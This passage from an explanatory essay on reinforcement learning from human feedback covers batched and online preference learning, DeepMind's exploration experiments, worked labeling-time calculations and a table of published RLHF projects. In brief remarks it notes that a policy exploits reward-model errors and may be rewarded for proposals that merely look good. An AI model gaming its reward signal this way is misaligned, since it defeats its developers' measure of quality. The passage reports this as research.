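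A team needs more rounds if it wants more than protection against the worst case. When one arm is much better than the rest, a learner that sees each result before its next choice finds that arm early and loses very little. Matching that takes about $\log T$ rounds for $T$ choices, or around 14 for a million. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) gives results of this kind for learners that see only which of two options wins, as in labelers' comparisons. In *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* (2022), a learner also needs about $\log T$ rounds to come close to the best sequential methods.

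Meta's five versions of Llama 2 and six rounds for Llama 3 are near the lower figure, though this is probably a coincidence. A language model breaks several of the assumptions behind it:

- A bandit has a fixed list of arms, and each batch narrows it. Policy training produces answers that were not on the list, and judging these is the main purpose of a new round.
- Results for a bandit's arm are independent measurements around a fixed average, so more of them always help. A reward model's errors on similar answers are related, and the policy seeks out the errors that raise its score.
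- Regret counts every poor choice made along the way. A team training a policy does not mind if labelers see poor answers, as long as the final policy is good. In the four-batch plan, the last 602,000 choices simply repeat the arm that looks best, and a labeling team could skip them.
- A bandit learner can use a batch of any size. The plan's first batch of 1,600 comparisons would have been too small to train any of the reward models in OpenAI's over-optimization study.

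The theory still supports the weaker conclusion that a handful of growing batches should capture most of the benefit when new labels mainly serve to choose among answers the model can already write. It does not show that so few rounds are enough for a policy to reach answers that the starting model almost never writes.

### Coverage and exploration

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) bring the theory closer to RLHF in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They treat each prompt as a context, each answer as an arm, and the goal as the usual reward minus a KL penalty. Like Zhu's team, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and that labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.

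Their analysis covers learning from a fixed set of comparisons, learning from new ones, and a mixture of the two. Ordinary RLHF on a fixed set is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the comparisons cover every kind of prompt and answer, which is infeasible because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. Zhu's team proposed penalizing answers that are rare in the data, so that the set has to cover only the answers a good policy would write.

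New comparisons provide that coverage when the fixed set lacks it. Xiong and colleagues prove that a learner benefits from choosing its comparisons strategically and updating its policy after each batch. Their practical version repeats DPO on new answers, and several of the same researchers later developed this approach in *RLHF Workflow*. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, their methods beat ordinary DPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with them won 34.79% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The guarantees apply to the simplified reward and do not show how many rounds a real model needs.

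### Fresh labels and better questions

Google DeepMind ran the most direct comparison of schedules. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 choices, one for each prompt. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on real human feedback, made the choices. It picked at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so close pairs produced inconsistent answers, as they do with people. The team tried four schedules:

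- Offline: gather all the choices on the starting model's answers, then train.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, retrain the reward model and the policy from their starting points, and gather the next choices on the new policy's answers. This makes about eight rounds in 200,000 choices.
- Online: update both models a little after every 64 choices.
- Online with chosen questions: do the same, but ask about the pairs that should be most informative.

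All three alternatives did much better than offline collection. Online training with chosen questions needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training on 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. The team projects that a million choices would match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold reduction. This projection is much less certain than the tenfold result because it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many labels as any run used.

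Even the tenfold result may make the difference in quality sound larger than it is. If Aouad's formula holds here, offline training on 200,000 comparisons gains only about 11% more than training on 20,000, so a modestly better policy corresponds to many extra offline labels.

To choose questions, the system has the policy write sixteen answers to each prompt. One hundred small networks attached to the reward model each estimate which answer in a pair would win, and the system sends labelers the pair on which the estimates vary most. One example prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. A labeler's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model nothing about the task. The system picks "positive" and "Neutral." instead.

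Three of the same researchers had worked on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), which found that uncertainty estimates greatly reduced the number of questions needed. That project trained only the reward model and kept the language model fixed. The theory is still developing. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) deals with the problem that a comparison reveals only the difference between two rewards, so the usual bandit method of adding a bonus for uncertain options does not carry over directly.

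Asghari and colleagues also had to keep live training from collapsing, as earlier online methods had after improving for a while. Their training signal for the policy was the predicted chance that an answer would beat its rival, minus one half, and they prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to it. Versions that trained the policy directly on choices, without a reward model, were not competitive.

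The experiment does not isolate the effect of fresh labels, because the online versions also used the constant, several selected pairs per prompt and a different way of updating the policy. The same simulator made the training choices and judged the final policies, so a policy would be rewarded for matching any flaw in the simulator's preferences. The simulated choices also came back instantly, which matters far more to a method that learns after every 64 answers than to one that stops eight times.

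### When one batch does as well

In the experiments with human labelers, fresh labels helped GPT-2's summaries and Anthropic's chat assistant, but a single batch did just as well on GPT-2's style tasks. Coverage, the condition in Xiong's theory, would explain why GPT-2's summaries benefited and its style tasks didn't. The starting model could already write cheerful sentences, so the first batch contained most of what the policy needed to learn for the style tasks, but the starting model seldom wrote an accurate summary.

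How far a policy moves during training should matter for the same reason. InstructGPT, which did well with mostly older comparisons, probably never moved far from the answers that people had ranked. A team may therefore need only one batch to make small adjustments to a strong model, but will probably need several to teach a new skill.

Fresh labels may also seem to help more when the labeler is simulated. The largest savings come from simulations, while the human experiments show more modest benefits. A simulated judge applies the same standard to every pair, but OpenAI's labelers agreed less often once they were comparing summaries from a trained policy. Later human batches could therefore improve the reward model less than simulations suggest. None of the human experiments varied the number of rounds while keeping the number of labels fixed, so the leveling-off after three rounds has been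 seen only with a simulated judge.

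## How much of each round is spent waiting for people

Anthropic's weekly schedule in 2022 and Meta's six rounds for Llama 3 both depended on people finishing a batch of labels before the next policy could train. If each step starts only when the previous one ends, $R$ rounds take

$$T = R \times (t_{\text{label}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{reward}} + t_{\text{policy}})$$

The terms in brackets are the days a team spends labeling, checking the labels, training the reward model and training the policy. Labeling time is the total amount of work divided by the work people do in a day:

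$$t_{\text{label}} = \frac{N \times m}{60 \times W \times h}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $m$ is the minutes each one takes, $W$ is the number of labelers, and $h$ is the hours each of them works per day.

### A worked week

Suppose a team collects 5,000 comparisons per round, slightly more than Anthropic's 4,400 a week. Each comparison takes five minutes, and 20 people label for five hours a day. That is 417 hours of work at 100 hours a day, so the batch takes 4.2 days. The reward model then trains for half a day and the policy for two days. The researchers check labels as they come in, so checking adds no time.

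The round takes 6.7 days, and labeling accounts for 62% of it. The table shows what happens when the team buys faster computers, hires more people, or does both.

| Change | Labeling, days | Training, days | Round, days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 1 |
| Computers ten times faster | 4.2 | 0.25 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Infinitely fast computers | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Five times as many labelers | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
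| Ten times the speed and five times the labelers | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.1 | 6.2 |

The limit in the third row is Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took, so if people account for a share $p$ of the round, faster computers can speed up the round by at most a factor of $1/p$, which is 1.6 here.

These durations are invented, and in a real project training can take longer than labeling. The last set of labels in OpenAI's 2020 summarization project had 17,564 comparisons. At three to six minutes each, 80 contractors working five hours a day would finish them in about two to four and a half days. Training the larger policy would take five days on 64 GPUs, so Stiennon and colleagues might have gained more from faster computers than from more people. But the 80 contractors probably weren't all working at once, so labeling may have taken longer.

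Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes the labeling company's side of OpenAI's GPT-2 project. OpenAI wanted answers within 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate, the 60,000 labels for the largest runs would take 12 hours, and Scale AI says the process ran over a few days. The total amount of work was manageable, but it was hard to return each answer quickly and to keep quality up without having labelers check each other's work.

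### What more labelers do not shorten

Hiring more labelers splits the reading among more people, so 100 labelers finish the example batch in less than a day. Several other parts of the human time shrink much less, or grow.

Part of the wait is the time needed to get a single judgment, which includes reaching a free labeler and passing any checks as well as reading. On most projects, Scale AI sent each task to several people, sometimes one after another. It also held finished batches until it had updated its estimates of each labeler's reliability, then had people redo the doubtful tasks. This normally took days. To meet OpenAI's time limit, the company dropped both steps and returned each answer after one person had worked on it.

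Labeling each comparison more than once multiplies the work, but people can shorten the wait by labeling in parallel. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. In the example week, three labels per comparison would take 20 people 12.5 days instead of 4.2. Using 60 people would bring the time back to 4.2 days, at three times the cost of collecting one label per comparison.

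New labelers also have to learn the task. If the team spends two days training its 80 extra people before they start, the first round takes 5.3 days instead of 6.7, which is a small saving. Over five rounds, the total falls from 33 days to about 19, provided the new people stay. Ziegler and colleagues found something similar with quality control. To identify good workers, they had to pay for test questions that never entered the experiments and throw away the work of people who failed. In a short run, this could easily take more labels than the run itself used, but a team could spread them over several tasks by keeping the reliable workers.

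Hiring more labelers shortens each round, but it can make careless workers harder to find because the team has much weaker evidence about each person. Suppose the team in the worked example compares people through a shared pool of questions, as OpenAI did for summarization, and takes 20% of everyone's questions from it. With 20 labelers, each person answers 50 shared questions per round. With 100 labelers, each person answers only 10. Someone choosing at random between two options gets at least 7 out of 10 right about 17% of the time, but at least 35 out of 50 less than 1% of the time.

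Some faults appear only after many people have worked on the task, and fixing them takes another cycle. Scale AI had labelers pick the most vividly descriptive of four continuations. During the work, an audit showed a dip in quality, and the average time per question was falling. The most descriptive continuation was usually also the longest, so a labeler who always picked the longest one could pass the company's hidden test questions and earn more than someone who read carefully. The company added test questions in which the longest answer was wrong. It could not have written these questions in advance without guessing the shortcut. For the same reason, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* used quality analysis and human evaluation to refine its prompts and give annotators specific feedback.

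Labelers sometimes wait for the computers too. At one point, Scale AI gave its labelers a copy of an old project to keep them in practice until OpenAI sent more questions. The number of open questions equals the labeling rate times the turnaround, so 5,000 labels an hour with a 30-minute turnaround means 2,500 open questions. OpenAI's system guaranteed only 1,000, enough for 2,000 labels an hour at that turnaround. The 5,000 figure may be the total for several runs, or labelers may have answered in well under 30 minutes.

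### Labeling while the next policy trains

In the example week, the 20 labelers are idle for 2.5 days of each round, and the computers are idle for the other 4.2 days. The team can overlap the labeling and the computing.

Labelers finish the first batch on day 4.2, and the first new policy is ready on day 6.7. They begin the second batch immediately, comparing answers from the starting model until the new policy is ready. They finish the second batch on day 8.3, instead of day 10.8 if they had waited for the new policy. From then on, a new policy comes out every 4.2 days, the length of the slowest stage. Five rounds take 23 days instead of 33.

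However, the labels are older. In the second batch, 3,000 of the 5,000 comparisons are of the starting model's answers and 2,000 are of the new policy's. Later batches are split the same way between the previous policy and the newest one.

Once the stages overlap, faster computers no longer shorten the cycle, because labeling still takes 4.2 days, but they do make the labels fresher. With computers ten times faster, the new policy is ready six hours after a batch closes, so labelers can compare its answers for 94% of the next batch. With 100 labelers instead, training becomes the slowest stage and the cycle falls to 2.5 days, but labelers have to finish each batch before the newest policy exists, so they compare only the previous policy's answers.

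The harm from this extra staleness is unknown for language models. Six-hour gaps between labels seemed to do little harm in the Atari experiments of 2018. But the researchers updated the reward model many times in each run. A language-model policy trained against a frozen reward model for two days may move further from the answers people judged.

Overlapping rounds also brings back some of the trouble with live labeling. Labelers are already producing the second batch while researchers read the first, so if the first batch shows that people are rewarding the wrong thing, some of the second has been collected under the same instructions. A team that expects to rewrite its instructions should probably not overlap the first round or two.

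Some projects overlapped labeling with other work less directly. Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the two earlier sets of comparisons while people were still collecting labels for the weekly rounds. This kept the computers in use, although training the weekly policies still had to wait for labels. Meta collected 14 batches for five main versions of Llama 2, so its labelers evidently kept working between versions.

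### The projects side by side

The published record gives counts of labels much more often than it gives times.

| Project | Human labels | Rounds | Who labeled | Required turnaround | What slowed the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and robots, 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | 5,500 per Atari game | labels throughout each run | contractors | no time given | contractors worked at uneven rates |
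| GPT-2, 2019 (Ziegler and colleagues) | up to 60,000 per run | 20 reward models in one run | Scale AI freelancers | under 30 minutes | training paused if labels ran short; bad labels came to light late |
| Summarization, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | 64,832 | four reward models | about 80 contractors | no time given | training and supervising labelers took much of the researchers' time |
| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | 33,207 rankings | no number given | about 40 contractors | no time given | realistic prompts were scarce at first |
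| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 (Bai and colleagues) | about 162,000, of which 22,000 in the weekly rounds | about five | Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 20 of whom produced about 80% of the data, and Upwork workers | no time given; new models about once a week | best-of-16 answers kept labelers waiting |
| Llama 2, 2023 (Touvron and colleagues) | 1,418,091 | 14 weekly batches, five policy versions | annotators, no number given | no time given; one batch a week | no delay reported; choices became harder |
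| Llama 3, 2024 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | no total given | six | annotators, no number given | no time given | no delay reported |

Only the GPT-2 project published a limit on how long an answer could take. We can't infer turnaround time from a weekly schedule, because a label from Monday may sit unused until the batch closes on Friday. None of the seven projects reported how its calendar time was split between people and computers, so outsiders can't calculate the real equivalent of the 62% in the worked week.

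More labelers would also not have prevented most of the delays in the last column. More freelancers would have helped when GPT-2's labels ran short, but they would not have produced realistic customer prompts for InstructGPT or made sixteen answers appear sooner on an Anthropic worker's screen.

### Does the wait limit AI progress?

A team cannot run its rounds side by side, however many labelers it hires, because people cannot judge the second policy's answers until the first round has produced that policy. Each round includes some human time that faster computers don't shorten, so that time takes up a larger share of the round as computing improves. In the example week, making computing ten times faster raises labeling's share from 62% to 94%. If this continued, the speed of human judgment would set the speed of training.

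For ordinary preference labels, the wait is short and hiring more labelers can shorten it further, so it isn't a serious limit. The five rounds in the worked example include 21 days of labeling, which falls to about four days with 100 labelers. Finishing the whole batch in one hour would take 417 people working at once, and Scale AI was already planning for thousands of labelers in 2019. Using more labelers mainly costs more money, but it also leaves weaker evidence about each person's work. Overlap removes some of the remaining delay.

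AI judges remove more of the wait. If a model labels the 5,000 comparisons almost instantly and people check 300 of them, the checking takes 25 hours of work, or a quarter of a day for the 20 labelers. The round falls from 6.7 days to 2.75, most of which is computing. Tenfold faster computing then shortens the round to half a day, including the checking. That is a 5.5-fold speedup, compared with 1.5-fold when people label every comparison.

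Human labeling may nevertheless keep growing. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay on the companies that sell labels, describes two opposing trends. More laboratories are using RLHF, and using it more heavily, while better models leave less of the work to people. The essay predicts that the second trend will eventually outweigh the first but leaves the timing uncertain.

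The argument is much stronger for tasks that take an expert hours to judge. At two hours per comparison, the same 5,000 comparisons would take 10,000 hours, or 100 days for 20 experts. Even with an AI judge, 300 human checks would take the experts six days, more than twice the 2.5 days of training. A company would also find it harder to hire 400 suitable specialists than 400 general freelancers.

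Demand has moved toward more skilled judges. OpenAI told reporters in June 2025 that it had decided over the previous 6 to 12 months that Scale AI was not the best fit for its needs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). OpenAI was building models that imitate human reasoning and agents that carry out tasks with little input from users, and it wanted more data expertise than Scale AI could provide. Scale AI had itself gradually moved from a large force of contractors doing simple labeling toward better-paid ones. We can infer little from this about how long skilled judges take or how often a training run has to wait for them.

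A team can also shorten each judgment. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues suggested training models to help people evaluate outputs quickly and accurately on tasks where people cannot easily tell whether an answer is good. If such help cut a two-hour judgment to 20 minutes, the 300 checks would take one day instead of six. But people may come to rely on the model and accept its mistakes. To test for this, the team would have to have some experts make the full two-hour judgment without help.

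Assistance cannot shorten a judgment that depends on something that has not happened yet. In the medical trial where doctors measured infections six months after treatment, more doctors would not have shortened the wait. If a policy proposes laboratory experiments, an expert can say today which proposal looks better, but finding out which one works means running both. A team can avoid the delay by training on the expert's opinion, but it then risks rewarding proposals that merely look good. If it trains on the results instead, using an AI judge does not shorten the wait.
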